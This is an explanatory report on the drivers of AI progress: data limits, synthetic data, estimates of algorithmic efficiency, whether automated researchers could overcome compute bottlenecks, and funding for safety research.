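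Computer code is another substitute. In tests with 4.2-billion-parameter models, Muennighoff and colleagues replaced up to half of the ordinary text with Python code without lowering average scores on language tasks. Filtering helped less than they had expected when the text was already fairly clean. Keeping only the text that another model predicted most accurately improved the results, but removing documents with overlapping passages did not.

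### Synthetic text and model collapse

Language models can write far more text than anyone could train on. OpenAI's systems alone were reportedly producing 100 billion words a day in early 2024, or about 36 trillion a year. But training on this text could cause model collapse, in which models trained on the output of earlier models gradually produce text less like human writing.

Suppose one document in 1,000 mentions a fact, and a model that has learned this frequency perfectly writes 1,000 documents to train its successor. There is a 37% chance that none of them mentions the fact, in which case the successor cannot learn it. Other rare facts and unusual styles disappear in the same way over later generations, and the loss is permanent. If each generation also trains on the original human text, the fact remains in the training data.

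The experiments broadly fit this picture. Villalobos and colleagues reviewed studies in which repeated training on generated text made output more uniform and less realistic, and others in which mixing in human text reduced the damage. Kim and colleagues had a 300-million-parameter model write text, then trained a new model of the same size on that text and the original 200 million tokens together. The new model clearly outperformed the first. The generated text contained no outside information, so the gain must have come from learning more from the original tokens. But this experiment covered a single generation, and the most serious predictions of collapse concern many generations with little or no human text.

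Paraphrasing keeps generated text closer to its source. Qin and colleagues had a model rewrite each document up to 16 times, for example as a table or a set of questions. At 20 fresh tokens per parameter, training on these versions beat repeating the originals for models below about 50 million parameters, but did worse above about 190 million. They expect paraphrasing to be useless for models with 7 billion parameters or more. But they also cite studies in which rephrased text made training three to ten times faster, and one team has used it in training sets of trillions of tokens. Their paraphraser had only 1.7 billion parameters, and a better one might help more. Their compute totals leave out the paraphrasing, so even small models gain less per unit of compute than the results suggest.

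Synthetic data has worked best where a program can check the answers, as in mathematics, programming and games. Removing the mistakes adds information the model did not have. AlphaGeometry, a Google DeepMind system, learned to solve olympiad geometry problems entirely from generated examples. Ordinary prose can't be checked this way, and a quality filter can accept a fluent but false paragraph as easily as a true one.

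## How much progress comes from better algorithms, and do those gains themselves need compute?

A developer that cannot get more chips or text can still build better models by using what it has more efficiently. Researchers measure this by comparing the compute used to train models from different years that perform equally well. If a 2023 model matches a 2021 model using a ninth of the training compute, algorithmic efficiency has risen ninefold in two years, or threefold a year. In most of these studies, "algorithmic" progress includes every improvement except extra compute, even better training data.

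### Effective compute

Suppose a developer's largest training run uses 10^25 FLOP. The compute for its largest run grows fivefold a year, the rate Epoch AI estimates for leading language models, and its methods become three times as efficient each year. After two years, its largest run uses 2.5 × 10^26 FLOP, and each FLOP does as much as nine did before. The run's effective compute is therefore 2.25 × 10^27 FLOP, 225 times the starting amount. On a logarithmic scale, extra compute accounts for 59% of the increase and better methods for 41%.

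The result depends heavily on how fast efficiency improves, which is much harder to measure than the number of chips. The two-year increase would be 100-fold if efficiency doubled each year, and 2,500-fold if it grew tenfold each year.

### The first estimates

In 2020, Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown rebuilt 15 well-known image-recognition models and found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, a landmark 2012 model, had fallen 44-fold by 2019, halving about every 16 months. In *Revisiting algorithmic progress* (2022), Erdil and Besiroglu pointed out that such figures depend on the level of performance chosen as the target. Old methods need only a little more compute than newer ones to reach an easy target but might need enormously more to reach a hard one, so the newer methods look far better when the target is hard. Erdil and Besiroglu calculated that the choice of target could change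 the estimated rate of progress by about a factor of ten.

Erdil and Besiroglu fitted a scaling law to more than a hundred image models. They estimated that the compute needed to reach a given performance halved every nine months (95% confidence interval: 4 to 25 months). They attributed about 45% of progress in image recognition to compute, 45% to algorithms and 10% to more data.

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) applied a similar method to more than 200 evaluations of language models from 2012 to 2023. It found that the compute needed to reach a given performance halved about every eight months, with an interval of 5 to 14 months, which is a gain of about 2.8-fold a year. Growth in compute contributed more to performance than better algorithms did.

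The method in *Algorithmic progress in language models* starts from the Chinchilla formula and replaces the parameters N and training tokens D with effective amounts that grow over time:

N_eff = N × e^(g(Y − Y₀))

D_eff = D × e^(h(Y − Y₀))

Y is the year, Y₀ is a reference year, and g and h are fitted growth rates. Training compute is proportional to N × D, so the compute needed for a fixed loss falls by a factor of e^(g+h) each year. A halving time of eight months means that g + h is about 1.04.

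This formula assumes that all developers have equally good methods in a given year. But the companies with the most compute may also have the best methods, and the fit can then attribute the effect of one to the other. According to Epoch AI, Parker Whitfill has argued that the true growth rate could be up to nine times slower. With newer data, the 95% interval for the estimate widens to between 1.5-fold and 64-fold a year. The formula also assumes that a better method saves the same proportion of compute in small and large runs, which later turned out to be doubtful.

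### Putting many benchmarks on one scale

Loss on old text collections misses much of what users want from a model, and most benchmarks become too easy within a year or two. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, therefore combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. They gave each model a capability M and each benchmark a difficulty B and a steepness s, and fitted

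score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s(M − B)))

A model scores 50% when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. GPT-4's estimated capability is 1.60 and GPT-5's is 2.65, so on a hypothetical benchmark with difficulty 1.60 and steepness 4, GPT-4 would score 50% and GPT-5 over 98%. Models tested on different benchmarks can still be compared if enough other models were tested on both. The zero point is arbitrary, and the researchers set it at the difficulty of WinoGrande, an older language test.

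Epoch AI uses the same method, with rescaled numbers and newer results, for its Epoch Capabilities Index. A single number doesn't show where a model is unusually strong or weak. Claude models, for example, did better than predicted on a programming test and worse than predicted on one that used images.

On this scale, the leading models improved by about 0.55 units a year. When the researchers allowed the rate of improvement to change once, they estimated 0.35 units a year before April 2024 and 0.69 afterwards. This is only moderate evidence that progress sped up, because their method also detected an acceleration in 38% of simulations that had none.

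To separate algorithms from compute, they used

M = k × ln F + b

F is training compute in FLOP, k is the capability gained from more compute, and b is the quality of the methods. The estimate of k comes from three families of Meta's Llama models, because the models within a family differ in compute but share a training recipe. The average k was 0.168, and b rose by 0.297 a year among leading models. The compute needed for a fixed capability therefore fell about sixfold each year (e^(0.297/0.168)).

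This figure is based on 12 models. Using only the Llama 2 family gives a factor of 4, using only Llama 3.1 gives 20, and the full uncertainty range is 1 to 50. The Llama 3.1 estimate is higher because compute seems to add little capability in that family, so the calculation attributes more of the progress to better methods.

### Catching up is faster than leading

Developers can reach a known level of capability with less training compute than they need to reach a new one. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's Technical Governance Team, estimates how fast the compute needed to catch up fell between 2023 and 2025. For each of several capability levels, it tracks the models that reached that level with less training compute than any earlier model. The compute required fell by a median of 16-fold a year and a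 weighted average of about 60-fold. For the following year, the paper forecasts a fall of about 20-fold, with an 80% interval from 2-fold to 200-fold.

The rates for individual levels ranged from twofold to about 30,000-fold a year, so the method is very sensitive to a few models. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* also compares two models from Alibaba's Qwen series. The second came seven and a half months after the first and performed better with about a tenth of the training compute, a rate of about 40-fold a year. But it cost more to run because it wrote much longer answers, so part of the saving in training was lost at inference.

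Distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one, also reduces the compute needed to catch up. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of BERT's performance for about 3% of its training compute. But DistilBERT needed an already trained BERT to learn from, and the usual calculation leaves out the compute used to train BERT. A company copying last year's best model benefits from these savings, but the leading developer has no better model to copy.

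| Estimate | What it covers | Fall in required compute per year | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022 | Image recognition | 2.5-fold | 1.4 to 8 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Pre-training of language models | 2.8-fold | 1.8 to 5.3 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Leading models on many benchmarks | 6-fold | 1 to 50 |
| MIRI, 2025 | Catching up with known capabilities | 20-fold | 2 to 200 |

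The newer estimates are higher partly because benchmark scores include some gains from reinforcement learning and other later training, which a study of pre-training loss leaves out. The scores may also overstate progress, since developers increasingly train models to do well on popular tests. Anson Ho, first author of both Ho et al. studies, gives a best guess of about tenfold a year for all training, with an 80% interval from twofold to 50-fold.

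Estimates of algorithmic progress may agree without confirming each other. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* discusses three that imply halving times of 8, 6 and 7½ months, but two concern training efficiency and the third concerns inference, so their agreement is largely a coincidence.

### Which inventions produced the gains?

If efficiency improved tenfold a year, DeepSeek-V3 would be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier. Epoch AI finds this hard to explain because the two models have fairly similar designs. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to trace efficiency gains to particular inventions. They set out to explain a 22,000-fold gain between 2012 and 2023, which they inferred from the 2024 study of language models.

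Researchers took a small modern transformer, replaced one component at a time with an older version, and measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same loss. Most of the newer components saved less than half the compute. The modern transformer was 7.9 times as efficient as an LSTM, a leading type of language model before 2017 that reads text one token at a time and carries a running summary forward. Multiplying the gains from the individual changes would have given a factor of 21.7, so the improvements partly overlapped.

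Even with generous allowances for inventions they could not test, they could explain less than a 100-fold gain at this scale. They then trained transformers and LSTMs of several sizes, with up to 29 million parameters, to see whether the gap grew with compute. The transformer's reducible loss fell as C^(−0.093) and the LSTM's as C^(−0.067), where C is compute. To match a transformer trained with compute C, an LSTM therefore needs compute proportional to C^(0.093/0.067), or about C^1.39. The transformer's advantage thus grows as C^0.39, or about 2.4 times for every tenfold increase in the transformer's compute.

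An invention like this is scale-dependent, meaning that the proportion of compute it saves changes with the size of the run. The switch from Kaplan's split between model size and data to Chinchilla's is also scale-dependent. The two splits give similar results in small runs, but Kaplan's wastes more and more compute as runs get larger. By contrast, later changes to the transformer's components saved about the same proportion at every size tested.

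Gundlach and colleagues extended these trends to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, their figure for a notable model's training compute in 2023.

| Change | Estimated efficiency gain |
|---|---|
| From LSTMs to transformers with Kaplan's split | 352-fold |
| From Kaplan's split to Chinchilla's | 3.7-fold |
| Other changes | 2.6-fold |
| All together | about 3,360-fold |

The two scale-dependent changes together increase efficiency about 1,300-fold. Because efficiency gains multiply, the researchers compare their logarithms, and on that measure the two changes account for 88% of the total gain. The "other changes" include an assumed twofold gain from mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token.

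Developers with little compute got much less from the same inventions. At 10^16 FLOP, the total gain might be only 20-fold, less than the 32-fold gain that ten years of Moore's law would bring. A small laboratory would then have gained more from better chips than from better algorithms. It could also dismiss a valuable invention because the advantage is hardly visible in small runs.

The measured rate of progress also depends on the model chosen for comparison. Gundlach and colleagues considered a series of mixture-of-experts models trained with more compute each year. These models' efficiency advantage over LSTMs grows by 63% a year, but their advantage over ordinary transformers stays at twofold. By that second comparison, there is no algorithmic progress.

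### How far the reconstruction can be trusted

The largest transformer in these experiments used roughly 2 × 10^17 FLOP, so the results for 2023 assume that the trends continue over a further 65,000-fold increase in compute. Over that range, a modest error in the exponents has a large effect. When the researchers changed the gap between the two exponents by 25% in either direction, while holding the loss at 10^16 FLOP to its measured value, the total gain ranged from 485-fold to nearly 36,000-fold. The two scale-dependent changes still accounted for most of the gain, so their large share is better supported than the total.

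The comparison also assumes that the LSTMs were about as good as they could be. Researchers have spent years learning how to scale transformers and much less time on LSTMs, so better settings for the LSTMs might narrow the gap. The figure for Chinchilla's split also assumes that developers followed Kaplan's advice before 2022.

That figure uses the Chinchilla study's original constants, which contained errors. With the corrected constants, the same calculation gives about 2.4-fold instead of 3.7-fold, but the scale-dependent share stays at about 88%.

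The 22,000-fold gain they wanted to explain is 6.5 times their total of 3,360-fold. The real shortfall may be larger, because efficiency growing 2.83-fold a year, the rate they quote from the 2024 study, would rise 22,000-fold in slightly less than ten years and about 93,000-fold in eleven. Better data could explain some of the difference, since they tested every model on the same collection of text and left data improvements out of the total.

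### Is algorithmic progress really data progress?

Beren Millidge's *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) argues that better data explains most of the recent gains. Qwen3 uses nearly the same architecture and training set-up as Llama 2 but performs far better. Millidge attributes this almost entirely to its training data, which was larger and much better suited to the skills that benchmarks measure. Llama 2's data was mainly ordinary web pages, while Qwen3's also included vast amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and exam-style questions. Millidge admits that the argument rests on experience in the field and suggests testing it by training old and new designs on old and new data with the same compute.

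In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) combined published model recipes from 2019 to 2025 with public text collections from the same years, using up to 10^19 FLOP per run. They tested the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks, most of them multiple-choice. Moving from the 2019 data to the 2025 data improved results as much as a 12-fold increase in compute, while moving from the 2019 recipe to the 2025 one was equivalent to a 3.7-fold increase. On a logarithmic scale, about two-thirds of the gain came from data.

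These gains also overlap. Multiplying them together would give a 44-fold gain in efficiency, but when Patel and Han changed both the recipe and the data, efficiency rose about 15-fold over the six years, or 1.57-fold a year.

The result covers a narrow set of skills. One collection that included scientific papers, computer code and legal opinions did worse than the simpler 2019 collection, probably because the benchmarks tested little of that material. Careful data selection may also matter less for large models, which can learn from more varied text. And the experiment could not measure one of the main benefits of better model design, preventing very large training runs from failing.

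The two studies are fairly consistent. Gundlach and colleagues found that the largest gain came from the transformer, which appeared in 2017. They estimated that four later changes to it together saved only about a quarter of the compute in small models. Patel and Han started from a 2019 recipe that already used the transformer. So a major change of architecture could explain much of the progress up to 2019, and better data much of the progress since.

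Better data takes money and expert labour as well as compute. Millidge estimates that the data suppliers Scale AI and Surge AI each had revenue of around $1 billion, mostly from labelling data for large AI companies. Developers need some compute to test which data helps, and much more if they use large models to generate it.

### What would happen if compute stopped growing?

If the main inventions improve efficiency more in larger training runs, part of the measured progress came from making runs larger. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* uses an earlier version of the reconstruction by Gundlach and colleagues to estimate how much. From 2017 to 2025, efficiency doubled about every seven months for developers whose compute grew with the leading models. For a developer that stayed at 10^18 FLOP, it doubled about every 13 months, and nearly all of that gain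 came from the switch to transformers.

These doubling times correspond to gains of about 3.3-fold and 1.9-fold a year. A developer whose compute stopped growing would therefore lose both the growth in chips and part of its usual efficiency gain. In the example at the start, effective compute grew 15-fold a year, but with constant compute and the slower efficiency rate, it would grow only 1.9-fold. Even that may be too high, because developers can switch from LSTMs to transformers only once.

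Some supporters of limiting the size of training runs fear that better algorithms would soon let developers reach dangerous capabilities below the limit. Forethought argues that if most algorithmic gains depend on larger runs, a limit would work for longer than these supporters expect.

Finding new methods may also require compute. A comment on the forum post *Algorithmic Improvement Is Probably Faster Than Scaling Now* argues that most past innovations would not have happened if the price of compute had never fallen. Published papers often present an invention as a clever insight, but researchers may have reached it through many failed experiments that they could not have afforded without cheaper compute. If so, we cannot tell from the historical rate of algorithmic progress what researchers would achieve without growing compute. Epoch AI cites supporting testimony from Alex Paino, who worked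 on pre-training GPT-4.5 and said that many ideas look good in small runs and then fail in large ones.

The objection is a strong reason not to simply extend the old trend, but it does not show that algorithmic progress would stop. Researchers could still find methods that save compute at every scale, and Forethought notes that the larger runs possible today may have made possible inventions that nobody has found yet. More research labour might also make up for some of the missing experiments.

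Recent progress is some evidence that better models do not always require larger training runs. Epoch AI observes that models improved over the year before its review without much growth in training compute, and thinks better data explains this more easily than algorithms whose benefits depend on scale. But OpenAI's total computing power grew severalfold in 2025, so its researchers probably had far more compute for experiments even if the largest training runs barely grew.

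## Could more researchers, human or automated, make up for limited compute?

Researchers improve algorithms by thinking of changes and testing them, and most of the tests involve training models. A company can speed this up with more researchers or more chips for experiments. AI systems that do research could add to the research workforce far faster than any company can hire people. The benefit would depend on how much more a larger workforce can do with the same chips.

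### How much compute goes to experiments

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024, and another $1.8 billion on running its models. Only about $500 million of the $5 billion went to the final training runs of models it released, such as GPT-4.5. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data, basic research and models that OpenAI never released.

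These figures are rough. The total comes from documents that OpenAI showed investors in September 2024, so it includes projections for the last months of the year. Epoch AI estimated the cost of GPT-4.5 from ranges for the number of chips, the length of the run and the hourly price. Multiplying the low ends gives about $130 million, and multiplying the high ends gives about $1.2 billion, which is still less than a quarter of the research budget.

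Two smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, disclosed their research spending when they sold shares in January 2026. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that final runs took 22.6% of it at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai. MiniMax's figure fits the expectation that companies behind the leaders need fewer experiments because they can copy methods that already work, but Z.ai's doesn't. These are percentages of spending, and chips are idle more often during experiments, so final runs probably account for a larger share of the FLOP.

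Companies evidently think experiments are worth the cost. But their budgets don't show how much faster the companies would progress with more researchers and the same chips.

### A formula with a ceiling

Economists often describe two inputs that partly replace each other with a constant-elasticity production function:

Y = [αK^ρ + (1 − α)L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Here Y is the pace of algorithmic progress, K is research compute and L is research labour, human or automated. All three equal 1 today, so Y = 3 means progress at three times today's pace. The parameter α is the weight on compute, and at today's levels 1% more compute raises the pace by α%. The parameter ρ determines how easily one input can replace the other, and the elasticity of substitution is 1/(1 − ρ).

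If ρ is negative, L^ρ shrinks as labour grows. With ρ = −0.4, a thousand times as much labour reduces it from 1 to 0.06. With unlimited labour it disappears, and if compute stays at 1, the formula becomes

Y = α^(1/ρ)

With equal weights, the maximum speedup without more chips is 0.5^(−2.5), or about 5.7, no matter how many researchers there are or how clever they are.

Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) traces the ρ value of −0.4 to an earlier argument by Epoch AI, which cited an estimate of about 0.7 for the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital in American manufacturing. Other economic estimates of ρ range from about −1.2 to −0.15. The table keeps compute fixed and the weights equal.

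| ρ | Elasticity of substitution | Pace with 10 times the labour | With 1,000 times | With unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.50 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.7 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 2.8 | 10 | 32 |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 3.0 | 18 | 1,024 |
| 0 | 1 | 3.2 | 32 | no ceiling |

A small change in ρ changes the ceiling enormously but has little effect on the gain from the first tenfold increase in labour. The ceiling also depends on the weights. With ρ = −0.4, it is about 20 if compute has a weight of 0.3, but only 2.4 if the weight is 0.7.

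Even with a low ceiling on how much extra labour can speed up research, a lot of progress is possible. At 5.7 times today's pace, three years of algorithmic progress would take about six months. Once research reached the ceiling, its pace would fall if new ideas became harder to find, because adding labour could no longer offset the difficulty.

### Opposite answers from the same data

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure substitution in AI research itself. They collected data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek for 2014 to 2024, 27 company-years in all. If each company chooses the cheapest mix of inputs, then

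ln(K/H) = σ × ln(w/r) + constant

K is research compute, H is the number of staff, w is the wage, r is the price of a unit of compute and σ is the elasticity of substitution. If the price of compute halved relative to wages, a company would use 1.6 times as much compute per researcher with σ = 0.7, and six times as much with σ = 2.58.

Their estimate was 2.58. Compute had become much cheaper relative to wages, and the companies had bought so much more of it that wages fell as a share of their spending, as one would expect if compute and labour replace each other easily.

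Whitfill and Wu then tried another version, because a test on a small model may reveal little about a large one. They counted how many experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest models, instead of measuring raw compute. As those models grew, each such experiment became more expensive relative to wages, yet the companies spent a growing share of their money on compute, as if they couldn't manage with fewer experiments. In this version, they estimated σ at −0.10. In theory, σ can't be negative, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, the value at which extra researchers would achieve nothing without extra experiments.

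The data aren't enough to determine which version is right. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research compute in most years, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. In the version with large experiments, this amounts to assuming that the number of experiments never changed. Epoch AI's breakdown suggests that OpenAI spent about nine times as much on other research and development as on final runs. Using the wrong ratio wouldn't matter if the true ratio stayed constant, but nobody outside the companies knows whether it did.

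The higher estimate also depends on the data and method used. Using only data from 2020 onwards lowers it to 1.49, with a margin of error that includes values well below 1. Calculating compute prices differently lowers it to 0.89.

Whether σ is above or below 1 matters for what some researchers call a software intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve AI algorithms faster and faster without any new chips. Their formula for algorithmic efficiency, A, has the same form as the one in the time-horizon forecast by Whitfill and colleagues:

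dA/dt = θ × A^φ × F^λ

F is the research effort that compute and labour produce together, and θ is a constant. λ again measures how strongly progress responds to effort, and the faster ideas get harder to find, the lower φ is. Better algorithms let a company run more automated researchers on the same chips, so research labour grows with A. If σ is above 1, F eventually grows in proportion to A, and progress then explodes if φ + λ is greater than 1. Whitfill and Wu think that is possible.

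If σ is below 1, fixed compute caps F, and progress explodes only if φ alone is greater than 1. But if φ were greater than 1, a constant human staff could already have set off the explosion, which they find implausible.

### Objections to the ceiling

Forethought accepts that compute may eventually limit automated research but expects a much higher ceiling than the manufacturing estimates imply. Those estimates come from data in which the ratio of labour to capital varied by about a factor of two, while automated research could change it by many orders of magnitude. The estimates also measure the effect of adding workers but do not measure the effect of workers thinking faster or better.

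Labour and capital replace each other more easily over long periods, perhaps because companies find new ways of working that suit the labour and capital they have. This can take years in a factory, but Forethought suggests that fast automated researchers could reorganise their work in days or weeks.

Better researchers could also learn more from each chip by running smaller experiments, designing them more carefully and stopping unpromising ones early. In a survey that Forethought cites, eight AI researchers guessed how much faster a company would progress if all its researchers were as good as its best one instead of its median one, and the median guess was six times. That would exceed the ceiling of 5.7 without adding any researchers, though eight guesses are weak evidence.

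Better algorithms also reduce the compute each experiment needs. If efficiency doubles, a company can run twice as many automated researchers and twice as many experiments on models of a given ability. Research effort then doubles for any value of σ, and the condition for an explosion is again φ + λ > 1. But this works only if researchers can keep learning from models of that ability. If they need experiments close to the size of the largest models, and those models keep using all the available compute, the number of experiments doesn't rise.

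Forethought replies that such experiments can't be essential, because the number of them the world could run has fallen over the past decade while algorithmic progress has not slowed. This is only partly convincing, since a single company may have kept its number steady. A company that now spends $100 million on a final run instead of $1 million can still run 500 tests, each a thousandth the size of the final run, for another $50 million.

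The history of AI raises a separate problem for the formula. By one rough count, compute for AI experiments grew about 100-million-fold between 2012 and 2025, while labour grew only 1,000- to 10,000-fold. Suppose the two inputs are in balance today, with ρ = −0.4 and 10,000-fold growth in labour. The formula then implies that in 2012 compute was so scarce relative to labour that doubling the number of researchers would have sped up progress by only about 1.5%. If the inputs were instead in balance in 2012, the formula implies that compute is now so plentiful that more of it would hardly help, yet companies are spending tens of billions of dollars to get more.

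This is a strong argument against the simple formula with a strongly negative ρ. It is weaker against the version that counts large experiments, since their number has changed far less than raw compute. In that version, companies have to buy much more compute just to run the same number of experiments.

Critics of the ceiling also imagine a company with OpenAI's chips whose researchers think ten times more slowly than OpenAI's and are at best as good as OpenAI's median employee. This company would presumably progress much more slowly, perhaps at a tenth of OpenAI's speed. It would be an odd coincidence if the benefit of better researchers ran out at exactly the level of today's staff, so researchers ten times as fast as today's, and all as good as today's best, might make progress ten times as fast.

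In the formula, however, cutting labour has a larger effect than adding it. With ρ = −0.4, a tenfold cut in labour makes progress about four times slower, while a tenfold increase makes it only 2.4 times faster. A defender of the ceiling can also argue that the slow company would have more chips than its staff could use, unlike today's companies, whose researchers keep asking for more compute. But extra chips would probably help even the slow company, since it could search automatically through many designs. The thought experiment makes a very low ceiling harder to believe but doesn't rule one out.

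Forethought concludes that ρ is most likely between −0.2 and 0, and that compute would then matter little until labour had grown about 100,000-fold. The table suggests that compute starts to matter sooner. With 1,000 times the labour, progress is ten times as fast if ρ is −0.2 and 32 times as fast if ρ is 0. Forethought gives a 10–40% chance that effective compute will at some point rise 100,000-fold in under a year without more hardware.

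### How much research do AI systems already do?

The companies' own figures show a steep rise in 2026. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says its staff went from asking chatbots for short pieces of code to using agents that write and edit whole files. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) collects several of these self-reported measures. Anthropic says its engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Staff there estimated that Claude made them about four times as productive. In Anthropic's comparison of decisions about AI research, Claude Mythos Preview did better than human researchers 64% of the time, up from 50% for models released in 2025.

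In September 2026, Anthropic also rated Claude as "leading" 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. It used its own models to make the ratings.

OpenAI has mainly reported how much its researchers use AI. It said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. A chart that Willison (2026) reproduced from an OpenAI report shows the median researcher's daily spending on agents rising from almost nothing in February to about $600 in late August. At 250 working days a year, that is $150,000, as much as many engineers earn.

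These figures are better evidence of how much agents are used than of what they achieve. Even after a 100-fold rise, agents could still account for a small share of research compute, and more code may not lead to more discoveries. People's estimates of their own productivity are also unreliable. METR's survey of technical workers in early 2026 found self-reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, well below Anthropic's fourfold figure. An earlier METR study found that AI made experienced programmers less productive.

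Outside tests have been less impressive. METR gave six models up to $10,000 each to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that volunteers compete to train as fast as possible, and the models contributed little. They started from a version that people had already improved many times; according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, volunteers had made training 33 times faster in 82 steps. METR estimated that each further 1% speedup took a person about 16 hours, or roughly $2,500, mostly spent on ideas that failed. At that rate, $10,000 of human work would make training about 4% faster.

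In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents a broader task, which was to answer two questions from research that had not yet been published. Agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 did all the engineering, but the researchers who had originally worked on the questions rejected both results. Two cases are too few to show how often agents fail, but they are consistent with agents being better at running experiments than at judging the value of the results.

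In *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?*, Ramez Naam (2026) reads OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat. If he is right, the extra spending on agents has not yet made them better at research, the work that matters most here. METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier suggests otherwise. That estimate is also of the pace of progress itself, which code and spending don't measure directly.

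### Could AI research keep speeding itself up?

AI assistance can double a company's pace of progress without starting a runaway process, which requires each improvement to lead to further improvements large enough to keep raising the pace. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, a theoretical paper from September 2026, compares the strength of this feedback with how quickly further progress becomes harder. According to the paper, the feedback can become strong enough for a runaway process before anyone sees progress accelerate, and progress can also be rapid while the feedback is still too weak.

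Cunningham and colleagues tried to put numbers on the feedback. They ask when progress would accelerate with no growth in human staff, compute or data, and find that this happens if

(return to research) × (response of research to capability) × (response of capability to algorithms) > 1

The return to research is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research inputs. Cunningham and colleagues assume that both triple every year, so the ratio is 1. They estimate that making algorithms 1% more efficient raises the Epoch Capabilities Index, their measure of capability, by about 0.065 points, which makes the last factor 6.5. The product therefore exceeds 1 if a one-point rise in the index increases research effort by more than about 15%.

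Nobody has measured that response directly, so they estimated it roughly from Anthropic's fourfold productivity figure. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when it was unclear whether AI helped engineers at all. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded. The gain would have had to be roughly tenfold to reach the threshold.

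Even 9% per point is probably too high, because Cunningham and colleagues think staff overestimated their gains, and because faster engineers do not speed up the parts of research that depend on compute. But 9% is an average, and the gain per point may have risen recently. If the first eight points had brought only a 1.3-fold gain in total, the last eight would have brought about 15% each, right at the threshold.

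The threshold is also uncertain. If algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year, as Anson Ho estimates, and the other assumptions stay the same, the return to research would be about 2.1 and the threshold around 7%, below the 9% estimate. In a 2026 note for METR, two of the paper's authors call their calibration "very loose" and say they cannot rule out a substantial acceleration. The calculation helps show which quantities matter, but it is weak evidence that the feedback is still below the threshold.

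An acceleration could also begin and then fade. Suppose training has two parts that use equal amounts of compute, and AI researchers can improve only one of them. If they make that part 100 times as efficient, the whole run still needs 50.5% of the original compute, so overall efficiency nearly doubles, and further work on that part could never raise it past double. AI systems may be especially good at improvements that a program can check quickly, such as making existing code run faster, and less useful for designing new kinds of model.

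*An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares a research agent to a robot that helps pick apples. The robot soon clears the low branches, and how many more apples it can pick depends on how high it can reach. So a burst of easy improvements is poor evidence that the agent can keep up the pace.

Limited compute could also weaken the research loop. Additional researchers may need more compute for experiments. If new algorithms help mainly in larger training runs, as the transformer did, automated researchers could also find methods that the company lacks the chips to use. However, better models also bring in revenue, which pays for more chips. Cunningham and colleagues show that this economic loop could sustain an acceleration even when the research loop alone is too weak. The economic loop is slower because the company has to wait for data centres and chip factories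 to be built.

### Experiments that could settle it

Ho and Whitfill argue in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* that both sides of the debate rely on shakier data than most people realise. A company could give randomly chosen teams different amounts of labour and compute and compare their progress. Cunningham and colleagues suggest reducing the cost by using AI agents as the extra labour. A still cheaper option is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

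Asking managers how much twice as many researchers would speed up progress would reveal little about the ceiling, however. In the formula, with equal weights and fixed compute, doubling labour speeds up progress by 38% if ρ is −0.4 and by 41% if it is 0, and no manager could guess accurately enough to tell the two apart. With 100 times the labour, progress would be about four times as fast if ρ is −0.4 and ten times as fast if it is 0. No company could hire enough people to test this, but one might be able to run enough agents.

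## What resources does safety research have, and would more of them speed it up?

AI companies can pay for capability research partly by selling better models. Safety researchers outside those companies have little to sell and rely mostly on funding from donors and governments. That funding has risen several-fold since 2024, but the number of these researchers seems to have grown much more slowly.

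### Money

Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) shows the increase most clearly. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is the field's largest donor and gets most of its money from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. It committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding (recruiting and training people for the field) in 2024, and $351 million in 2025. It expects to commit over $1 billion in 2026, and committed $352 million in August alone.

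Some of these commitments cover several years, so $1 billion in commitments in 2026 doesn't mean researchers will spend $1 billion that year. For example, Redwood Research will receive more than $70 million over two years, and Epoch AI will receive $68 million over three.

Coefficient Giving's largest AI safety grant so far is $160 million for Resolution, a new organisation led by Geoffrey Irving that plans to automate part of alignment theory. According to Resolution, $108 million is the base amount and the other $52 million depends on how well it hires and how much compute it needs. The two sides agreed on the grant within six weeks of their first conversation.

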